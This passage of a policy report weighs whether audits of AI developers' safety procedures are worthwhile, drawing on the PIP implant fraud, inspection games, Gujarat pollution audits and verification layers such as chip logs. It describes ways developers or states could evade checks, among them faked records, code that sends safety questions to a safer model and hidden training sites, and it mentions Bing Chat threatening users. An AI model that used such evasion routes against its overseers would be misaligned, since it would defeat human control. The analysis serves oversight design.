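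TÜV examined the implant's design file and audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It certified the implant's design in March 2004, less than three weeks after PIP applied, and again in May 2009. The approved design used a medical silicone gel made by the American company Nusil.

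From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel of its own. Employees hid the gel when they knew auditors were coming. PIP also deleted purchases of unapproved materials from its computer records and gave the auditors extensive paperwork about the gel it claimed to use. TÜV never found the substitution. A commercial court in Toulon later noted that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis and had told PIP's management before each visit. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the finished products.

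PIP could pass these audits with either gel, so a pass was almost no evidence of which gel was in the implants. Surgeons and patients who took the CE mark as evidence about the gel were badly misled.

The fraud came to light because a surgeon reported problems and reports of other incidents increased. The French regulator, then called Afssaps, asked PIP for an explanation, did not get a satisfactory one, and inspected the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010, according to ANSM's *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013). On the second day, an inspector found suspicious drums by chance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'AFSSAPS doit parer aux attaques*. The regulator suspended sales on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the implants might rupture early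 and the gel could cause inflammation.

Rupture reports had given only a slow, faint sign of the problem. Doctors reported 5 ruptures in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 32 in 2009, then 212 in 2010, after the implants had left the market and people knew what to look for. TÜV told the court that PIP's rupture rate had been similar to other manufacturers' until 2007 and had risen noticeably only at the end of 2009.

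The courts took much longer to decide who was responsible. In the criminal case, they convicted PIP's managers of fraud and recognised TÜV as one of the victims, a ruling that became final in 2018 (Medtech Insight, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, 2018). The civil courts disagreed about whether TÜV had nonetheless been careless. The Toulon court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, which meant hundreds of women had to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

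In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the necessary steps if it has evidence that a device may not comply. The Cour de cassation applied this rule in October 2018 and overturned the 2015 decision. According to Jones Day (2019), the court held that the auditors should have investigated further because TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw-material records.

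Those records showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted the purchases it wanted to hide but had not invented Nusil purchases to explain its output. In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable in a second set of cases. It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each for anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). A Paris court also found TÜV liable that May, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

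In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV had been at fault, but it overturned the award of damages. It did so because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and well before the November 2004 audit that should have revealed it. The case then went to a court in Lyon to decide what TÜV owed.

It is uncertain whether a surprise visit would have exposed PIP sooner. The Aix court thought it necessarily would have, because employees hid the gel only when they expected an audit. An official French report was more doubtful because the deception was so elaborate, but still recommended more unannounced inspections (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances*). The purchase records are a stronger argument against TÜV, because it could have compared them with production without catching anyone in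 the act. TÜV objected that this would have meant separating one gel from many other materials and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. That objection is reasonable for a small shortfall, but TÜV should have asked the supplier about a whole year without a purchase.

Critics of procedural checks can fairly cite PIP as a case of false assurance. Other cases include firms that collapsed soon after clean audit opinions, Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons under international safeguards, and the Soviet Union's concealment of a biological weapons programme behind its declarations. But PIP is weaker evidence that verifying an unproven procedure is pointless, because PIP had departed from the approved procedure and more thorough verification would probably have caught it. Someone inspecting an AI developer could similarly compare the computing power the developer has used with the training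 runs it has declared.

### Would clearer attestations solve the problem?

If the harm comes from misreading, clearer attestations could reduce it, but a plain statement of what the auditor did not test would have to appear wherever people see the pass. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports follow a standard structure and state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Regulators and insurers would probably read such a report carefully, but the public may see only a summary or a headline. A patient choosing an implant was unlikely to know that TÜV's legal role was narrow, and a CE mark has no room for an explanation.

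Publishing how many developers pass would also help. Dividing the share of all models that are safe by the pass rate gives an upper limit on the share of passing models that are safe. In the example, 70 per cent of models are safe and 85.5 per cent pass, so at most 82 per cent of the passing models can be safe, even if the check never fails a safe one. The government could therefore have discovered its mistake without knowing the likelihood ratio. For a pass to justify release in that example, the pass rate would have to be below 78 per cent. With only a handful of frontier developers, the observed rate would be a rough guide, and people would still disagree about the initial 70 per cent. Even so, if every developer passes, a pass gives no reason to be more confident that a model is safe.

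The French courts held TÜV liable partly because its auditors had looked at the purchasing records. If clear limits on scope make auditors responsible only for what they examine, some may decide to examine less. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum scope.

Another reply is to let attestations expire. PIP's certificates did expire, but TÜV renewed them after more audits of the same kind, so expiry dates alone did not protect anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose a better version, in which audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of these fails, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. If TÜV's approval had depended on PIP buying enough approved gel for the implants it made, and someone had monitored the purchases, the approval would have lapsed in 2004.

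The most important reply is that the critics may be comparing checks with the wrong alternative. In the example, a misleading check does great harm because the government would release nothing without a pass. If developers would instead release all 1,000 models without a check, stopping the models that fail would cut unsafe releases from 300 to 225, even if everyone misreads a pass. It would also stop 70 safe models. If failing has no consequences, all 300 unsafe models will be released with or without the check, which is why Apollo Research wants regulators to be able to block a release on an auditor's advice.

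The White House accord is closer to this last situation, because it does not make release depend on a pass. False assurance could still do harm by affecting other decisions. A hospital might give a model more responsibility because an auditor has approved the developer's controls, or a legislator might drop a stricter bill. Whether they do depends partly on how much they would have trusted the developer's own assurances. Someone who already believed the company would gain little confidence from a pass, but might learn a good deal from a failure.

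## The case for a minimum standard that also produces evidence

Someone can support checking compliance with unproven procedures without trusting a passing result. One argument for checking is that it stops neglect, such as releasing a powerful model without testing it at all. Another is that required procedures leave records from which researchers can learn what works. A minimum standard protects people only if the procedures have some chance of working, but the records can be useful even if the procedures turn out to be worthless, because regulators can then drop those procedures.

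The two arguments also call for different inspections. Enforcing a minimum standard requires an inspector to find out whether the developer ran the tests, while researchers who want to learn from the records need to know that they are true. A developer that skips a test breaks the rule either way, but it falsifies the records only if it invents a result instead of admitting that it skipped the test.

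### Ruling out plain neglect

A developer that runs no dangerous-capability tests will probably learn what its model can do only after its users have found out. Even a crude test sometimes reveals a dangerous ability. Inspectors also need little expertise to tell that a developer has run no tests, though they would need much more to judge whether forty tests are enough.

A government could instead set a safety target or tell developers exactly how to build their models. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when each approach works well. If officials can easily measure results, they can set a target and let firms decide how to reach it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe the technology. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation when results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change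 quickly.

Food safety meets both conditions. American meat inspectors used to inspect carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Food processors also vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules requiring each meat and poultry firm to work out where contamination could occur, set its own limits at those points, and keep records.

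In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that AI systems have so many designs and uses, and change so fast, that regulators cannot write fixed rules for all of them. They would have firms identify possible failures, plan how to reduce them, and keep watching for new ones. Regulators could also require practices such as red-teaming. Coglianese and Crum still see room for fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to someone who asks about self-harm.

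One of their examples is a self-driving test car that struck and killed a woman on a dark Arizona street in 2018. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but a reviewer could have noticed the gap in night-time testing without knowing how much such testing reduces crashes.

There are only a few frontier developers, and they probably resemble each other more than food processors do, so the condition about differences between firms holds mainly because their technology changes so quickly. Having so few developers also makes it possible to take the stricter approach of approving every plan in advance. Coglianese and Lazer note that this costs too much when a regulator oversees many sites, but an AI regulator could read every frontier developer's plan closely if it could hire people who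 understood the plans.

The Department of Agriculture's meat inspections show why that expertise matters. The department had inspectors at every meat plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. In 2000–01 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 cases the firm had not completed its hazard analysis, on which the rest of the plan depends. A minimum standard may therefore fail to prevent even basic neglect unless somebody competent reads the plans.

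It is less clear how much neglect there is to prevent in frontier AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring risk assessments and staged releases would not burden developers much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to them. But this also means a minimum standard would change little at those companies for now. It would matter more for a newcomer with no safety team, or for an established developer tempted to drop its promises because a rival was ahead.

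### Why thin evidence can favour rules about process

People who oppose AI regulation often say that governments should wait for better evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that whether to wait depends on the kind of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, whereas *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

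Waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less to disclose even if it later wants to be open.

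They propose fifteen objectives for governments, all of them rules about process or ways to support such rules:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their frontier models.
- Developers would document each model's intended uses and basic features, their own risk assessments and those of outsiders, their plans for reducing risks, and their monitoring after release. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
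- Regulators would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

Many of these rules would make a developer describe its practices without requiring those practices to be good. For example, a developer would have to say whether it has a way to shut down its models, but a truthful "no" would satisfy the rule. The proposal therefore gives more support to checking that documents are accurate than to checking that developers follow unproven procedures. Casper and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to improve conduct, because a developer that knows a court may read its risk assessment has a reason to take the risks seriously.

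They probably understate the costs. They say the main drawback of requiring developers to register large models is that some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration, but a full programme of required tests and audits could also take safety staff away from better work or give the public false assurance.

California put a version of the evidence argument into law with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". In the Carnegie report on carrying out that approach, Ziosi and her co-writers describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The writers see SB 53 as a way to ease the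 dilemma because it collects evidence for later rules.

The law has so far been a disappointing source of evidence. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it did not cover the OpenAI hack. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had warned that the law's high bar for incident reports might deprive governments of useful information. Developers must report incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report a model's deception if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Much of what researchers know about this year's less harmful incidents comes from companies that chose to publish it.

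### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Once a law defines what is enough, developers that do more may cut back. Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's incentives suggests a further problem. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to study its own risks. It sees a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that would earn it $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 on average. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it:

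(0.10 × $1 million) − (0.10 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm would now prefer not to do the study, even if it were free. A developer that must follow whatever safety framework it publishes has a similar reason to promise little in it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator in this position has to enforce planning as well as compliance with the plan. For AI developers, that would mean setting minimum requirements for the contents of a framework.

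A minimum standard can also become a political maximum if legislators treat the subject as settled, or if a weak national law replaces stronger state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using California's law as the national standard. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

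California's minimum has been rising so far. In September 2026, amid alarm about rogue AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). This is only about a year of evidence, and public alarm may have contributed more to the change than the records produced under the law.

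### When early procedures freeze

Regulators who approve a procedure early may be slow to let firms replace it. Officials in the Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the food safety plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms might keep outdated plans until the regulator could review new ones, or change their plans and operate for years without a review. Either problem would be worse in frontier AI, where a developer may replace its main model within months.

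California avoids this problem by letting developers change their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This also lets a developer lower its own standard. A regulator could limit that by fixing the purpose of a procedure and leaving the method open, for instance by requiring developers to test before every release whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, without specifying which test to use. But if the wording is too loose, inspectors will struggle to decide what counts as a breach. Coglianese and Lazer describe a compromise in which regulators put the details in non-binding guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as binding.

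### What a rule needs in order to teach anything

Suppose a regulator has records of 40 model releases. The developers ran a long red-teaming exercise before 20 of them and a short one before the other 20. From this alone, the regulator can tell how common long exercises are but not whether they help. If it also recorded whether users found a serious flaw within three months, it could compare the two groups.

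| | Releases | Serious flaw within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Long red-teaming | 20 | 4 |
| Short red-teaming | 20 | 10 |

This is encouraging but not conclusive. If the length of the exercise made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The comparison may also be biased. Developers might spend longer on the models that worry them most, which would make long exercises look less useful than they are. Or the most careful developers might run long exercises and also take other precautions, which would make the long exercises look more useful than they are.

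If developers had run the long exercise before all 40 releases, researchers would have had no other releases to compare them with. The two arguments for required procedures therefore conflict, because a minimum protects people best when everyone complies, but researchers learn most when practice varies. A regulator can get some of both benefits by requiring every developer to meet the minimum and logging how their procedures vary above it. Each developer would record which version of a procedure it used, when it changed the procedure, and why.

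Developers could also vary their safety procedures on purpose. For example, a developer could run its usual monitor on all its AI agents' tasks and add a stricter monitor to a randomly chosen half, so nobody would lose an existing protection. If 1 per cent of tasks normally go wrong and the stricter monitor halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 tasks in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large developer could probably collect data on that many tasks quickly.

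Researchers will probably learn less about safety than about reporting from differences between state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as laboratories trying various approaches. Comparing their laws may show which reporting rules produce useful documents. But the same few developers sell the same models in every state, so researchers cannot compare Californian models with models from New York.

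*Incident reports* would supply many of the outcomes. They should include near misses and the number of tasks or conversations in which an incident could have happened, so that researchers can calculate a rate. Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory central reporting system, which would let firms and regulators see whether an incident fits a known technical problem. They cite the US aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots.

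Regulators would have to decide whether courts may use these reports. Casper and colleagues want developers to fear what their documents will reveal, because that fear encourages care. It could also discourage developers from reporting problems that an inspector is unlikely to find. Governments faced a similar problem with companies' internal environmental audits. According to Coglianese and Lazer, governments tried to assure firms that they would generally not use the audits against them. A regulator could protect prompt reports of near misses and still let courts see the records of incidents that hurt someone.

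Finally, the rule needs a *date for review*. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law covers the right models and companies. Regulators should also review whether each procedure has changed a developer's decisions or reduced failures, and say in advance what result would lead them to drop it. Legislators could make the whole rule expire on the review date unless they renewed it, but a deadlock would then remove the minimum standard along with the procedures that don't work. It would be safer to keep the minimum in force and let individual procedures expire unless the regulator publishes a reason to keep them.

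## The case that checks make cheating more expensive

A minimum standard is aimed mainly at careless developers, but some developers may skip a procedure on purpose and claim they followed it. Checks can discourage this if they make cheating cost more than it saves. This argument comes from arms control.

### When cheating stops paying

In what game theorists call an *inspection game*, an inspector tries to catch somebody who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the idea from disarmament problems in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the aim is ideally to find a pattern of inspections that leads the other side to obey the rule.

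In the simplest version, a party cheats if what it saves exceeds the cost of faking plus the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose a developer would save 100 by skipping a procedure, would have to spend 20 on faking the records, and would pay a penalty of 400 if an inspector caught it. Cheating breaks even when

100 = 20 + (chance of detection × 400)

which gives a chance of 20 per cent. If the chance of detection is any higher, honesty is cheaper.

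Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most cheats. They can also deter it by making records harder to fake. If faking cost 60 instead of 20, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But if faking cost 20 and the penalty were only 50, no inspection could deter the developer, because it would still gain 30 if it were certain to be caught. The White House accord may be close to this case. It is voluntary, so a company that cheated would presumably risk little beyond its reputation and the government's goodwill.

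Deterrence also depends on how soon inspectors find a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time to the inspection model, which is the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspections have failed. A developer that skips a test to release an AI model early has most of what it wanted on release day, so an audit a year later will deter it only if the penalty still outweighs a year of sales.

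### What the deterred cheating was worth

The value of deterring cheating depends partly on how likely the procedure is to work. Arguments for inspection often leave this out and cover only whether cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

Suppose checks raise compliance from 60 to 90 per cent, the procedure would avert harm worth 1,000 if it works, and checking costs 30. The expected benefit is

0.30 × 1,000 × (chance that the procedure works)

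and this exceeds 30 only if the chance is above 10 per cent. That is a low bar, and many unvalidated procedures would probably clear it.

The threshold is higher once other costs are included. In the earlier example a developer saved 100 by skipping the procedure, so following it must cost 100. Raising compliance by 30 percentage points then costs developers another 30 on average. A critic might add that if the procedure doesn't work, passed checks will give false assurance that does harm worth 40.

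| Costs counted | The procedure's chance of working must exceed |
|---|---|
| Checking | 10% |
| Checking and extra compliance | 20% |
| Checking, extra compliance and false assurance | 29% |

The result also depends on how much cheating there was before the checks. If 85 per cent of developers already complied and checks raised this to 90 per cent, the procedure would need a 60 per cent chance of working to cover the cost of checking.

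If the harm is a catastrophe valued at 100,000 instead of 1,000, the 10 per cent threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Almost any procedure would then seem worth checking, even one with no evidence behind it. For very large harms, it is more useful to ask whether the same inspectors could avert more harm by doing something else.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how inspectors could catch cheats, but they leave it to others to determine whether the rules being checked work.

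### What makes records hard to fake

A developer can easily forge one test report, but it is much harder to make that report agree with the chips' logs, the data centre's electricity use and what the engineers remember. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others.

| Layer | What could expose a false record | Main weakness |
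|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign a log of the work they do | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Nobody has fully worked out how to check a whole workload from the samples |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips draw more power than the declared work needs | Power use is only a rough guide to computation |
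| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the violation | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

A signed log is of little use if the developer can delete entries. Inspectors could guard against this by accounting for the chips' time. If they know how many chips a developer has and that the chips ran almost continuously, a deleted entry leaves chip time that no declared work explains. Inspectors would still have to trust the chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the security of AI chips proved inadequate, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

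Inspectors can also re-run part of the declared work. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. An inspector can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result is roughly the same. Suppose a training run has 1,000 such segments and the developer has faked 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 50 random segments has about a 93 per cent chance of hitting at least one fake. If the developer has faked only one segment, her chance is 5 per cent, so she would also need tests that take little computation and cover every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights where somebody has joined two different training runs.

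Repeating the work doesn't help if the developer has built the deception into its code. For example, the code might send any question about safety to a second, safer model. An inspector who reran the safety tests with that code would get the same reassuring answers as the developer, so somebody also has to examine the code.

People are another source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people were involved, it would be 18 per cent, slightly too low to deter the developer in the first example. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office controlled by the inspectors, where employees could compare the developer's declarations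 with what they know of their own work. If all the visits were the same length, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The visits would become less effective if AI did more of the engineering and fewer people knew what was going on.

Several weak checks can add up to a useful deterrent. If three independent checks each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the same violation, together they have a 27 per cent chance. But a cheat who can choose between several violations will pick the one that inspectors are least likely to notice, so the overall protection is roughly as good as the protection against that violation. For example, excellent chip logs add little if nobody is looking for an undeclared second data centre.

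Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress on them. The technical checks are also mainly meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A set of safety tests probably takes far less computing, so a developer that skipped the tests might leave hardly any trace in its power use. To check such procedures, inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and on repeating the tests themselves.

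### How much deception an audit can detect

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor can see and how much she takes on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, read selected documents and interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
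| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Sample logs, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Verify the hardware and make unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts have not thought of |

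For deterrence, the important difference is between levels 2 and 3. Below level 3, auditors can find mistakes, sloppy work and gaps between policy and practice, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A company willing to deceive them as thoroughly as PIP deceived TÜV would run only a modest risk. Level 2 still makes faking harder, because a developer can't simply invent scores or submit a safer model than the one it sells. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model tested is the one in use.

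Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Level 3 requires a reliable account of how a company uses all its computing power, cryptographic records of how it trained each model, and software that detects undisclosed training. Level 4 also requires inspectors to prove that nobody has tampered with the hardware, partly by taking sample chips apart, and to use logging tools that are mathematically proven correct. Much of this technology is immature or doesn't exist.

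There are also organisational obstacles. A company would have to give outside auditors access to all its activities for years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. Level 4 would probably need government involvement and auditors with security clearances.

Money seems to be a smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, while frontier AI projects cost billions. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They also think that verifying an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards may require level 4. The motive to cheat is strongest under such an agreement, and the audit that could deter cheating is not yet available.

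### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether better incentives would make auditors more honest and factories cleaner. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

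Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
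- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers' repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so recruiting better auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

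Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

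Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, as the inspection model predicts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits therefore made punishment much more likely for heavy polluters but only slightly more likely for plants just over the limit.

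Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Assigning auditors at random would be harder with so few frontier developers and qualified auditors, but a second team could repeat a fifth of an auditor's safety tests without notice.

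The experiment is good evidence that checks can deter cheating, but it doesn't show that checking an unproven procedure is worthwhile. Gujarat's auditors measured an outcome, pollution itself. Because other researchers had studied the damage that pollution does, Duflo and colleagues could tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. For most AI safety procedures, nobody could yet make a comparable estimate.

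### Undeclared projects

A state can follow every agreed procedure at its declared laboratory while running a hidden project elsewhere. If that project is cheap and hard to find, even perfect inspections of the laboratory will not deter the state from running it.

Checks can still help by forcing a cheat to use a more expensive method. Suppose inspectors have made it hopeless to cheat at the declared laboratory, so a state would have to build a hidden site for 90 instead of faking records for 20. If it would gain 100 from cheating and face a penalty of 400 if caught, a 2.5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a state that expects a decisive military advantage might value the project at 1,000, and would then go ahead even if it were certain to be caught, unless the other side could impose a much larger penalty.

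The cost of a hidden project depends on what inspectors check at the known sites. Inspectors who only read test reports add nothing to it. If they account for all the computing at known data centres, the state cannot secretly borrow those chips and has to obtain others. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would make others harder to obtain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers started tracking all AI chips soon, and raises the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Such tracking could also support a separate proposal, a cap on computing power.

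Interviews at the declared laboratory might also expose a hidden one, because both need people with the same rare skills. An interviewer could ask what became of a senior researcher who left without taking another known job. Baker and colleagues point out that many others would know something about a hidden site, including builders, maintenance and security workers, chip and energy suppliers, and procurement staff. Inspectors would reach few of these people if they spoke only to the laboratory's safety team.

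Another useful rule would require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. A company could then earn little from a secretly trained model, because it could not sell the model openly. The rule would do less to restrain a state that wanted the model for cyberattacks or secret research, since outsiders might never see the model in use.

Procedural checks are least useful against a state that makes a secret copy of an approved model. The state could train the model at the declared laboratory, pass every inspection, then move a copy to a hidden site and remove its safeguards. This would take far less computing than training a new model, so inspectors looking only for large amounts of unexplained computing could miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip security features or network taps might contain a model, for instance by encrypting its weights so that only monitored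 chips could read them. Hiding a project will also become easier as the number of chips grows and developers need fewer of them to reach a given level of capability.

Even an agreement that deters cheating may leave a large risk if a country cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly advances its AI while its rival complies, and gives inspectors 12 months to discover this before the head start pays off. A 32 per cent chance of detection within that time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to find violations about six times as fast, and inspections on that scale might cost so much that countries would refuse to join.

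## The case that accepting inspection signals good intent

A state that accepts inspections has to spend money and staff time on them and reveal some of its secrets. These burdens can discourage a state from joining an agreement, but they can also make its decision to join stronger evidence of its intentions. A state that lets a rival's inspectors into its laboratories gives the rival a better reason to trust it than a state that only promises to comply.

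The argument comes from labour economics. Employers can't easily tell which applicants will be productive, and every applicant has a reason to claim they will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can help employers sort applicants even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for the less productive ones. Only the productive applicants then find a degree worth the effort.

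### When only a sincere state accepts

Suppose a rival's trust is worth 50 to a state, perhaps because the rival would then slow down its own military AI programme. The burden of inspection is 30 for a sincere state and 80 for a concealing state, which would have to move its hidden project or give it up. Accepting inspection would leave the sincere state 20 better off and the concealing state 30 worse off. Only the sincere state accepts, so the rival can tell them apart.

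Now suppose the concealing state can satisfy the inspectors by showing them a tidy laboratory. It then loses only 35 from inspection and gains 15 overall by accepting. Both kinds of state now accept, so the rival learns nothing from acceptance. Acceptance separates the two completely only if trust is worth more than a sincere state loses from inspection and less than a concealing state loses.

This calculation does not depend on whether the inspected safety procedure works. Even if the inspectors were checking useless tests, a state's acceptance would still be good evidence that it has no hidden project, provided that the visits would risk exposing one. This makes the argument attractive while so few safety procedures have been shown to work.

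Accepting inspection may signal good intent, but a sincere state can still build a dangerous model by accident, so a rival that treats good faith as evidence of safety is falsely reassured. If the aim is to reveal intentions, negotiators should choose whichever inspection best distinguishes sincere states from insincere ones, even if it has nothing to do with safety tests.

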